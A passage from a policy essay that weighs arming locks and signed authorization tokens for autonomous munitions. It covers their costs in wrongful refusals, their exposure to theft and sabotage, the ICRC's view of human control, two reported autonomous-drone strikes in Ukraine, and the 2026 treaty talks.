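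Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and sees political will as the main obstacle. Asia Times reports that 156 states voted in November 2025 for a UN resolution on the challenges of autonomous weapons, but there is no binding treaty for the inspectors to enforce. Altmann thinks states could start without one by depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary.

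### Blocking an attack or proving who ordered it

Recorders hinder commanders much less than locks do in the middle of a battle. A lock that fails to receive a valid message stops a legitimate attack, but if a recorder fails, the attack goes ahead and somebody has to explain the missing record. However, recorders only deter people who expect to answer for what they did, and ISIS, for example, would not have handed over its recordings.

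Investigators can sometimes get evidence without cooperation by examining drones that have been shot down or have crashed, as Kallenborn (2025) proposes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. The lack of any means of receiving remote commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, while the lack of a specialized AI chip is strong evidence that it could not have. Encryption and self-destruct devices can defeat such an examination. Wreckage is also much better evidence of what a drone could do than of who launched it, so Gubrud and Altmann's keys would still be needed to identify a person.

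The same signed approval can control whether an action happens and leave a record of it. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments, requires a signed approval for hazardous operations. The approval contains a hash of the settings, and the instrument will not run if any setting differs. The instrument stores each approval's one-use number, so each approval permits only one operation.

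Token 318, in the earlier example, was much looser, because two officers signed once and 24 munitions could then attack for 40 minutes. Under the laboratory rule, the officers would have to approve each of the 24 attacks separately. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would require this too, since they want "a human decision for each single use of violent force". A commander who sends munitions to search for targets beyond radio range can't decide on each attack, because nobody knows yet what the munitions will find. Some supporters of locks would therefore forbid the weapons that other supporters want to make safer.

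### Mission limits in a chip

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, is the most detailed proposal for letting commanders decide in advance. Blycha and colleagues designed it mainly for commercial AI agents, and their November 2026 paper treats defence as a special case. AULA registers each AI system under an identified legal person, which for a military system is the defence organization. The military system's rules of engagement and mission plan become legal documents that a computer can also apply. A planner writes the operation order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with programmable rules. Each rule specifies a condition, what the rule permits or forbids, and whom the system must notify. The officer who approves the plan is recorded as the source of its limits.

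A component called a "legal interlock" then checks each proposed action before the system takes it. The interlock is a rule checker, not itself a physical break in a circuit. It can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person, or forward it to another server for a decision. Machine learning may make the result stricter but can't turn a denial into permission. In a drone or weapon, the rules that matter during the mission run on a dedicated chip, so a denial takes effect in hardware.

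The chip receives its limits before launch, including the mission's area, duration and permitted classes of target. It goes on applying them if the link drops, and the system's authority ends when it reaches any of them, even if headquarters can't reach the system. A revocation stops the hardware as soon as it arrives. (Restoring permissions after jamming is a separate problem, which a Modern War Institute article raises.)

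Planners can also require several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer, to approve certain classes of engagement. Each approval passes through a separately administered system, which releases its share of a credential only if its own check allows the engagement. The attack can't proceed until enough shares have been combined. This is more secure than using the two-of-three signature rule with all the keys in one headquarters, because a single compromised computer can't authorize force.

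However, it is hard to require approval from several officers when a munition operates out of contact. If the officers approve before launch, they are approving a kind of attack rather than a particular target. If they wait until the munition finds a possible target, it needs a communications link when the link is least dependable.

The paper's worked example avoids this difficulty. In a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is expected to lose contact. Four rules on its chip govern each manoeuvre, and two more run on a server once the drone reconnects and returns its records. The drone has nobody to attack, and no enemy is trying to deceive it. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation as an open question. A supercomputer simulation is under way to compare the harm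 that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but no results have been published yet. The design also needs a formal model of the attacks it should withstand.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, described an early version of a key system for autonomous weapons. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a "codified key" containing a time stamp, the target's characteristics and whether the target seems hostile, friendly or neutral. The key then triggers one of 14 rules, some of which resemble later fail-safes. The weapon aborts if the key contains errors, waits for a new key if one key triggers conflicting rules, and disarms or destroys itself after capture. But authorization has to come from outside the weapon, and this weapon makes the key from its own sensor data. Most of the rules also need no human approval. If the weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it will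 label him hostile in the key and may attack.

### The shared argument

Leaving Musandu's self-generated keys aside, the proposals support roughly the same argument:

1. The weapon is disarmed by default and can't arm without a valid authorization. (Zittrain's weapons work by default until they expire, so they meet this only after the expiry date.)
2. Neither a malfunction nor possession of the weapon is enough to produce a valid authorization.
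3. Only people with the proper authority can issue an authorization, and a record shows who they were.
4. Authorizations can reach the weapons in time for the attacks that commanders want to make.
5. Therefore, armed forces can fit locks that prevent malfunction or theft alone from causing an attack, and that let investigators trace each attack to a person, without giving up the weapons' military use.

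The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends more than it may seem to on the premise about timely delivery, because a warhead that could never detonate would also be safe from malfunction and theft. The word "alone" matters too, since a lock can't stop an authorized munition from selecting the wrong target.

Later sections examine most of these premises. Capture is the main test of whether a thief can arm a weapon without an authorization. Jamming, false positions and the difficulty of delivering keys to thousands of munitions can affect whether authorizations arrive in time and whether their limits hold. When AI systems are part of the chain of command, it is less clear that an authorization reflects a decision by the person whose key signed it.

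A state could benefit from locks even if its enemies refused to fit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI chips could help secure a military's own chain of command, including democratic civilian control, but calls the use of such controls in drones and other physical systems "still quite speculative".

### More freedom to disperse weapons

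An argument from the history of nuclear locks may appeal more to commanders. American generals came to accept PALs because they could place locked weapons near the front with less fear of capture. Any level of command could hold the codes, as Wiesner noted in his White House memo, so headquarters could keep them until a crisis.

In the same way, an army could distribute locked loitering munitions among small units along a front. If the enemy overran a position, the army would lose the munitions, but the enemy could not fire them back as long as the locks held.

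The value of an arming lock depends on who captures the munitions. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, so a few captured crates would make little difference to either. They could matter a great deal to an insurgent group with no factories, the case Zittrain had in mind.

Zittrain also warned that governments might transfer more weapons because of the locks, and that if captors then learned to defeat them, the world would be worse off than before. Suppose that transfers grow by a factor *k*, the share of weapons captured stays the same, and captors defeat a fraction *f* of the locks. The number of usable captured weapons is then multiplied by *k* × *f*. If transfers double and captors defeat 30% of the locks, they end up with 40% fewer usable weapons, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If they defeat 60%, they end up with 20% more.

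## The case that locks cost too much in conventional war

A lock can also keep a munition from arming after a proper order, which is called a wrongful refusal here. On a nuclear weapon this would probably never matter, because nobody has used one in war since 1945. But armies use conventional munitions every day, and a soldier whose munition fails to arm may be facing the tank it was supposed to stop.

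### Who objects, and why

In 2011, as NATO governments considered whether to arm Libya's rebels, some people suggested fitting the weapons with a remote off switch. Experts cited in *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) said such a switch would be costly and complicated, and that few manufacturers would want to put a vulnerable link into their own product. David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency called the idea "incredibly risky" and said an enemy might capture the weapons and learn design secrets from them.

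Zittrain's proposal for expiring weapons met more detailed criticism three years later, when the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to it in *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) and his readers, mostly anonymous, posted objections. One pointed out that a missile may sit switched off in a bunker for twenty years, with nothing to power the clock that an expiry date needs. Another wanted soldiers to be able to pick up a comrade's weapon and fire it. A third wrote that a lock would leave a weapon in a constant "maybe" state, though he was talking about rifles. Blog comments are weak evidence of how locks would perform, but the point about the clock is sound. Technicians could set a munition's clock just before launch, but this would add a step.

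More recent critics worry about the radio link. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the "tether" to a human operator the one critical weakness of today's drones. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. A strike by one small drone also takes three to six people already, which leaves little labour for approvals. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute shares the concern about the link and wants drones to carry a machine-readable version of the commander's intent to fall back on when they lose contact.

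These arguments count heavily against a lock that needs a new message for every attack, but much less against an authorization token that a munition receives by cable before launch. Such a token could even include Corbett's fallback tasks. Michael Horowitz and Jack Shanahan argued for AI control in Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025). They were defending weapons that carry out missions on their own after a human activates them, and a lock could check for that activation.

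The Pentagon's civilian leadership argues more broadly that caution itself loses wars. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). In his AI strategy for the renamed Department of War (2026), he goes further and tells commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth was writing about AI and drones in general, but a lock required only by department policy would be an obvious candidate for a waiver.

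### The trade as an inequality

Consider one munition over its service life, and suppose that it receives one valid order to attack.

- *p* is the chance that, without a lock, it would make an unauthorized attack.
- *e* is the share of such attacks that the lock would stop.
- *H* is the harm from an unauthorized attack.
- *f* is the chance that the lock wrongly refuses the valid order. (In the earlier calculation about captured weapons, *f* was the share of locks that captors defeat.)
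- *V* is the value of the valid use that a refusal would cost.

The lock pays if *p* × *e* × *H* > *f* × *V*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 10,000, *e* is 0.8 and *f* is 1 in 100. Then *H* has to be more than 125 times *V* (0.01 / (0.0001 × 0.8) = 125). In a fleet of 100,000 munitions, ten would make an unauthorized attack. The locks would stop eight of those attacks and wrongly refuse 1,000 valid orders.

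This is the critics' best argument, and it gets stronger as munitions become more reliable. If *p* is one in a million, *H* has to exceed 12,500 times *V* for a lock to be worthwhile. In *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), a person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies asked Axios whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour is so catastrophic that the military should give up that use of AI. Axios' example was a weapon that destroys drone swarms but might fire on a civilian flight. An arming lock can't catch a misidentified target, so *e* is close to zero for that kind of error, and even a very reliable lock would not be worth fitting.

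On the other hand, most munitions miss. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarizes a statement by Anduril, an American drone maker, that heavy jamming early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. At those rates, an army would lose only 100 to 150 hits from 1,000 refusals, or about 13 to 19 for each unauthorized attack prevented. It could also make up for scattered refusals by launching about 1% more munitions. That works against a supply depot, which will still be there in ten minutes, but not for a squad with a tank coming at it, and for that squad *V* may be several lives.

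The inequality also leaves out the price of the lock. At an illustrative $50 each, 100,000 locks would cost $5 million, or $625,000 for each attack prevented. That is cheap if the attack would have killed a dozen people. In most cases, a lock's refusals to arm matter more than its price.

### Nuclear weapons and swarms

For a nuclear weapon, the assumption of one valid order per weapon is wrong. If the chance that a valid order ever comes is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of refusals is 1,000 times smaller, and *H* has to exceed only an eighth of *V*. An unauthorized nuclear explosion would easily meet that test. (A lock known to be unreliable could also weaken deterrence without anyone giving an order, which is roughly what worried the officers who resisted PALs.)

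Swarms are a harder case because their locks may fail together. Suppose an attack with 24 munitions needs at least 20 to get through the enemy's defences. If each lock independently has a 1 in 100 chance of blocking arming, the chance that five or more do so is about 4 in a million. If instead a single fault with a 1 in 100 chance blocks all 24, the average number of blocked munitions is the same, but the chance of losing the attack rises to 1 in 100.

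| Case | What *H* must exceed |
|---|---|
| One loitering munition | 125 times the value of the lost use |
| One nuclear weapon, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever receiving a valid order | One eighth of the value of the lost use |
| Swarm of 24, independent refusals | About 1/500 of the value of the whole attack |
| Swarm of 24, all refusing together | About 5 times the value of the whole attack |

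In the token design, all 24 munitions depend on the same message, so a failure to arm is likely to affect all of them at once. In the earlier example, at least two of the three officers were reachable 97.2% of the time. In the other 2.8% of cases every munition stays locked, and that alone raises the last figure in the table to about 15. Unauthorized attacks can also be correlated. A software fault that would set off all 24 munitions at once makes *H* much larger, which strengthens the case for a lock.

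The U.S. Navy experienced something like a shared refusal in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's software. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and lay "dead" in the water. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number affected at more than a dozen. Crews were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless the software was fixed immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it had fixed the fault.

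The boats had no arming lock, but they failed by stopping, as a weapon with a fail-closed lock would. A stopped weapon can still be dangerous. Reuters reported that in another Navy test that summer, a drone boat stalled and a second one hit its side and vaulted over the deck.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published measured values of *p*, *e* or *f* for arming locks on autonomous munitions. Even ordinary failure rates are hard to find. According to DroneXL (2025), when reporters asked about two crashes of Anduril's Altius drone, the company's spokesperson said it had logged more than 2,000 hours but gave no success rate.

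The rate of wrongful refusal, *f*, would be the easiest to measure. About 300 consecutive test launches without a refusal would show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 1 in 100, provided the tests included realistic jamming and tired crews. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 would require following about 30,000 munitions through their whole service lives, and a test range can't reproduce theft or capture. Estimating *e* requires paying skilled people to attack the lock, and their results are only limited evidence of what a determined enemy could do.

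Even good measurements would not settle *H* and *V*, because they depend on how much weight each victim is given. When a lock keeps a munition from arming, the harm usually falls on the army's own soldiers, while the victims of an unauthorized attack may be foreign civilians. An army that gives those civilians little weight will conclude that locks aren't worth using, and a government that gives them equal weight may reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

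### One key and a whole fleet

The refusals described so far were accidents, but an enemy could also cause them on purpose by stealing a key that disables munitions. Zittrain had expected this objection, and told Johnson and Alluri in *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (2015) that such sabotage was "the last thing you want".

The token design is vulnerable here because any one of the three officers can abort an attack, so an enemy needs only one key to do the same. If an enemy has a 1 in 100 chance of holding each key, as before, the chance of holding at least one is about 3 in 100, roughly a hundred times the chance of holding the two needed to arm munitions. Even an abort that only wastes an attack can get people killed in the middle of a battle.

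A stolen abort key does limited damage if each token covers only 24 munitions and the other two officers can quickly issue a new one. A command that permanently disabled munitions would be far worse, particularly if one message could reach all of them.

An attack on satellite modems provides a precedent. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how, on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an intruder got into the network that managed the company's modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and tens of thousands dropped off the network, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine. A factory reset could repair them, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The intruder didn't have to forge anything, because the modems accepted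 commands from the system that was supposed to control them.

The owner of an access list can deliberately cause the same effect. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals not registered in Ukraine, and Russian units that relied on them lost service at the same time. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said they had "lost all control", according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, and within four days he also reported that Russia had begun mass deliveries of substitute terminals.

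The same episode also gives some support to the case for locks, because an army at war managed to enrol most of a large fleet of terminals. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered their terminals and that the change caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems. However, those who missed the deadline lost service, which was a wrongful refusal.

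A supplier, rather than an enemy, might hold the key that disables a weapon. In a 2026 court filing, the Pentagon argued that the AI company Anthropic could try to disable its model "during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military was crossing its red lines, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic answered that it has no kill switch once the Pentagon deploys its model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon objected to even the possibility of an outside off switch, so an armed force would almost certainly insist on holding any arming keys itself.

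### Making refusals rarer or cheaper

One way to protect a fleet from hackers is to have no disabling command. Zittrain pointed out in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that his expiring weapons have this advantage, because a hacker who forges a renewal can only keep a weapon working for longer. But an enemy could still block the renewals. And without an abort command, an officer who sees refugees enter the target area can only wait for the authorization to run out.

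Designers could keep the abort and give every munition its own disabling key, so that a key stolen from one munition is useless against the rest. Separate keys wouldn't have helped Viasat if the management network could use all of them. Headquarters would also have to divide the keys among separate systems or limit how many munitions one command can disable, and someone would have to load a key into each munition.

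Another reply is to lock only some weapons. Zittrain proposed locks for tanks, helicopters, jets and anti-aircraft missiles and saw less use for them on small arms. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) similarly argues that the cost objection weakens as weapons get more expensive. Price is a poor guide for autonomous munitions, though, because a cheap one can still choose the wrong moment to attack. Sorting them by autonomy makes more sense. A drone that someone steers into its target already needs a person for every attack, so a lock would mainly protect against theft. Bondar and Mande say nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, so few locks would be needed for now, but the number would grow as armies adopted more autonomy to escape jamming.

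One of Schneier's readers suggested unlocking weapons before a mission. I find no better answer to wrongful refusal among the replies, because it lowers *V*. If a munition fails to unlock at the depot, a technician loses some time, but the same failure at the front may lead to a death.

 The lock would still protect the stockpile against theft, but it would no longer control munitions that had left for the front.

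A wartime override lets a commander switch off the authorization check altogether. The United States did something similar with Selective Availability, its former practice of deliberately making civilian GPS signals less accurate. According to another of Schneier's readers, quoting Wikipedia, so many American troops carried civilian receivers in the 1990–91 Gulf War that the military turned Selective Availability off until the war was over.

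But unauthorized attacks are also most likely in wartime, when weapons change hands and crews are under pressure. If the override in the fleet of 100,000 is on for 99% of valid uses and for 90% of the unauthorized attacks that would otherwise occur, wrongful refusals fall from 1,000 to 10, and *H* now has to exceed only 12.5 times *V*. However, the locks stop an average of 0.8 unauthorized attacks instead of eight. The override also needs its own key, and an enemy who stole it could remove the authorization check from every captured munition that accepts the key.

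## The case that a valid code is not human control

Some critics would object to calling an arming lock human control even if it worked for every proper order and no thief could open it. They care about whether a person has judged that a target is lawful to attack, and a valid code shows only that someone with a key approved something.

The most detailed version of this argument is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. The paper doesn't discuss arming codes, but its reasoning applies to them. Human Rights Watch has raised a related concern about gaps in accountability for AI weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

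### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, and lawyers call it a military objective "by nature". A hotel might qualify while troops are staying in it, and a truck while it carries soldiers to the front.

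A person's legal status can change within seconds. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both can change while a munition is in the air, because the harm depends on who is near the target and the advantage depends on how the battle is going. If an army sends loitering munitions against several radars to break one air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh each strike as part of the larger attack. Otherwise the commander has to justify each strike separately.

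The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty continues during the attack, so the ICRC considers instructions issued in advance insufficient on their own.

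An authorization token contains only what people knew or decided before they signed it. It can't include who will be in the truck at the moment of attack or whether a soldier will have just raised his hands. A longer code or a stronger signature wouldn't help, because nobody has that information when the token is signed.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC argues that the law requires people to make these judgments, and that they must do so when they activate an autonomous weapon because no person is involved afterwards. It does not conclude that a person must pick every target. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that others define an attack differently.

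This high standard requires the user to be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, whoever or whatever triggers it. The officers who signed token 318 in the earlier example would have to consider everything in 24 square kilometres that the software might classify as an armoured vehicle during the next 40 minutes.

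The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only under strict limits. Most autonomous weapons in use today operate under such limits. They typically attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost all have an operator who watches and can intervene.

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a ban on weapons whose effects the user can't understand, predict and explain. It is concerned, among other things, about machine learning that changes how a weapon behaves after activation. Including a software fingerprint in the arming token would help a little with this, but unchanged software can still behave unpredictably in situations it hasn't encountered before.

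### One target, a class of targets, or a launch

An officer might approve an attack on one identified target, on a class of targets in an area, or simply a launch.

| What the officers approve | Example | What they leave to the software |
|---|---|---|
| One identified target | A tank beside a bridge, which they are watching on video | How to reach the tank |
| A class of targets in an area | Armoured vehicles in a rectangle of 6 by 4 kilometres | Which vehicle to attack, when, and whether it really is armoured |
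| A launch | Munitions 601 to 624 may attack whatever they find | Everything about the target |

The same lock would open in all three cases because a target class of "any" matches everything. The log would record a valid authorization each time.

Only the approval of one identified target comes close to a human choice of target. The officers may still be wrong or in a hurry, and the situation may change before impact, but someone has looked at the target. Similarly, under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous.

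A person can also use careful judgment when approving a class of targets, but the share of civilian vehicles among those flagged depends heavily on the place. Suppose the area contains 12 tanks and 60 civilian vehicles, and the software recognizes 95% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average it will flag 11.4 tanks and 1.2 civilian vehicles, so about one flagged vehicle in ten will be civilian. If the area includes a town with 600 civilian vehicles, the software will flag 12 of those on average, and more than half of the flagged vehicles will be civilian.

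The software is equally accurate and the signatures equally valid in both places. A careful officer would see the town on the map and refuse to sign, but the lock accepts a valid signature whether or not the officer looked at the map.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had been using AI to choose its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarize that report.

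According to their accounts, the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It carried terrain images that could keep it on course. Near the station, the AI was supposed to find a type of target it had learned to recognize, reportedly propane tanks. But the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

The evidence that drones of this type were autonomous is fairly strong. They had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included this drone transmitted no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, and say that one held unencrypted code showing which kinds of object the system would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

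The evidence about this drone is weaker. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, whose reporters saw two other drones.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths and answers, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." This understates what the operators decided, because they also chose a specific petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find people. The software also doesn't seem to have mistaken the victims for propane tanks. The victims died because the drone failed to fly over a building on its way to the place the operators had selected.

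The strike is therefore a weaker example of a machine choosing whom to kill than some headlines suggested, but it is still a good example of missing human judgment. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so before attacking one, somebody has to establish that it is serving the enemy's forces at the time and weigh the likely harm to people nearby. Nobody could check again as the drone approached, because there was no link to it.

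Until then, according to Meduza, armed forces had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the more autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea, where no deaths from them have been reported.

### The test near Bakhmut

The other case is older, but it became public only when New Scientist reported it, on 10 June 2026 according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the magazine about a single test in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year.

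Ten quadcopters took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. They flew to the front line and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the AI looked for anything to attack within a set area, with no video and no link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

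The operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and these found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to a Ukrainian summary of the coverage, InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). A Swiss report by Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, adds that the drones destroyed a truck.

The only source for all of this is a man whose company makes drones, and Small Wars Journal treats his account as unconfirmed. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same coverage said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

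If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the operators approved a launch into an area and left every decision about the targets to the software. Nobody saw the strikes, so nobody knows whether the soldiers were fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender when the drones hit them. More reporting is unlikely to settle this, because the drones sent nothing back.

### Would a lock have made a difference?

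In both cases, people who controlled the weapons launched them on purpose. Locks work best against theft and malfunction, and neither seems to have played a part in the decision to attack.

| Lock or rule | Zaporizhzhia | Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|
| Enable code | The crew would have entered it | The crew would have entered it |
| Hardware interlock | It would have closed after a proper launch and authorization | It would have closed after a proper launch and authorization |
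| Geofence | A tight boundary around the tanks might have kept the warhead disarmed at the building | It would have blocked attacks outside the chosen area but not inside it |
| Expiring token | A check on target class might have kept the warhead disarmed if the AI had not yet recognized a tank | A class limited to vehicles would have blocked attacks on people whom the AI labelled correctly |
| A new approval for each target | The drone had no antenna to receive one, so it would have stayed disarmed | The drones had no link to receive one, so they would have stayed disarmed |

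The geofence might have saved three lives in Zaporizhzhia, depending on how far the building was from the tanks, how accurately the drone could measure its position, and how tightly the operators had drawn the boundary. A crew willing to send an unsupervised drone to a city petrol station might not have bothered to draw a tight one. Similarly, the officers in charge of the Bakhmut test could have entered "any" as the target class.

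Requiring a new approval for each target would have prevented both attacks, but only by making drones without a communications link useless. Gubrud and Altmann would welcome that result, but an army that sends such drones because the enemy is jamming its links would see the requirement as a ban on them.

Locks might have helped the investigation more, because some of the drones launched at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If they had carried signed tokens, investigators might have learned whose keys approved the attack. The risk of leaving such evidence is also a reason for an army not to fit locks. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and a token that authorized strikes on propane tanks wouldn't show that its signers meant to kill three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander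 whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face trial.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its expert group agreed in 2023 that control is needed to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General. States have not agreed on how much control or what kind. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", a phrase from its weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, while France wants a human to stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

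An officer who studies a map and signs a token for a class of targets could plausibly satisfy the American wording, but a strict reading of the French position would require the officer to approve the individual target.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an approach to a treaty that has wide support among states. The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation.

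The position paper also calls for operators who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon should destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose, much as some existing rules require for landmines. A token's expiry is a form of self-deactivation. The ICRC says that such a feature does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that if another weapon would let a person intervene to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon instead.

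By July 2026 the expert group had a detailed draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through it:

- Paragraph 32 would prohibit using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the law requires.
- Paragraph 36 would require human judgment and control, and lists measures for achieving them.
- Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover testing, including in realistic and changing conditions, and require weapons to identify and select targets predictably and reliably.

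Earlier drafts had also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The July draft dropped this restriction and did not ban targeting people. The ICRC proposed wording to restore the restriction and add a ban. With that wording, the treaty would have prohibited an attack like the one near Bakhmut, and probably the one in Zaporizhzhia too, since a petrol station is not military by nature.

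According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, were ready by August to negotiate from the group's text. The report the group adopted in September was weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down". Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the report is a good start but finds that it leaves a gap for jammed weapons, because once a weapon loses its link, only what people did before launch can count as control.

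The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how it was weakened. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

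The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia said that existing law was enough. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. JURIST reports that 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single state can block it. The existing laws of war still apply, but for now no new treaty sets limits on time, area or target type that a lock could enforce.

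### The reply from supporters of locks

Supporters of locks can point out that the ICRC's proposed limits closely resemble the fields of an authorization token. The token limits the area, the time and the class of target. Its list of serial numbers limits the scale, since 24 loitering munitions can make at most 24 strikes, and a signed abort lets a person intervene. The ICRC regards such limits as necessary for human control because without them nobody could assess every possible strike in advance. If the limits exist only in written orders, a software fault can carry a munition across the boundary and make that assessment nearly useless.

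Tighter limits also make the officers' judgment less likely to be out of date. Suppose groups of civilians enter the 24-square-kilometre area at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one group arrives during a 40-minute window is about 15%. If the officers cut the window to ten minutes and the area to a quarter of its size, the chance falls to about 1%, assuming arrivals are proportional to area. If a munition stays active over the full area for a whole day, the chance is almost 100%.

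This argument is a good reply to the claim that locks are irrelevant to human control, but it doesn't show that a lock is sufficient. The ICRC also wants these weapons used only where there are no civilians, and the token has no field for recording that. The officers could add one, but the chip would have nothing to check it against. Someone has to find out whether there are civilians in the area, and the lock will open even if the officers signed the token without checking.

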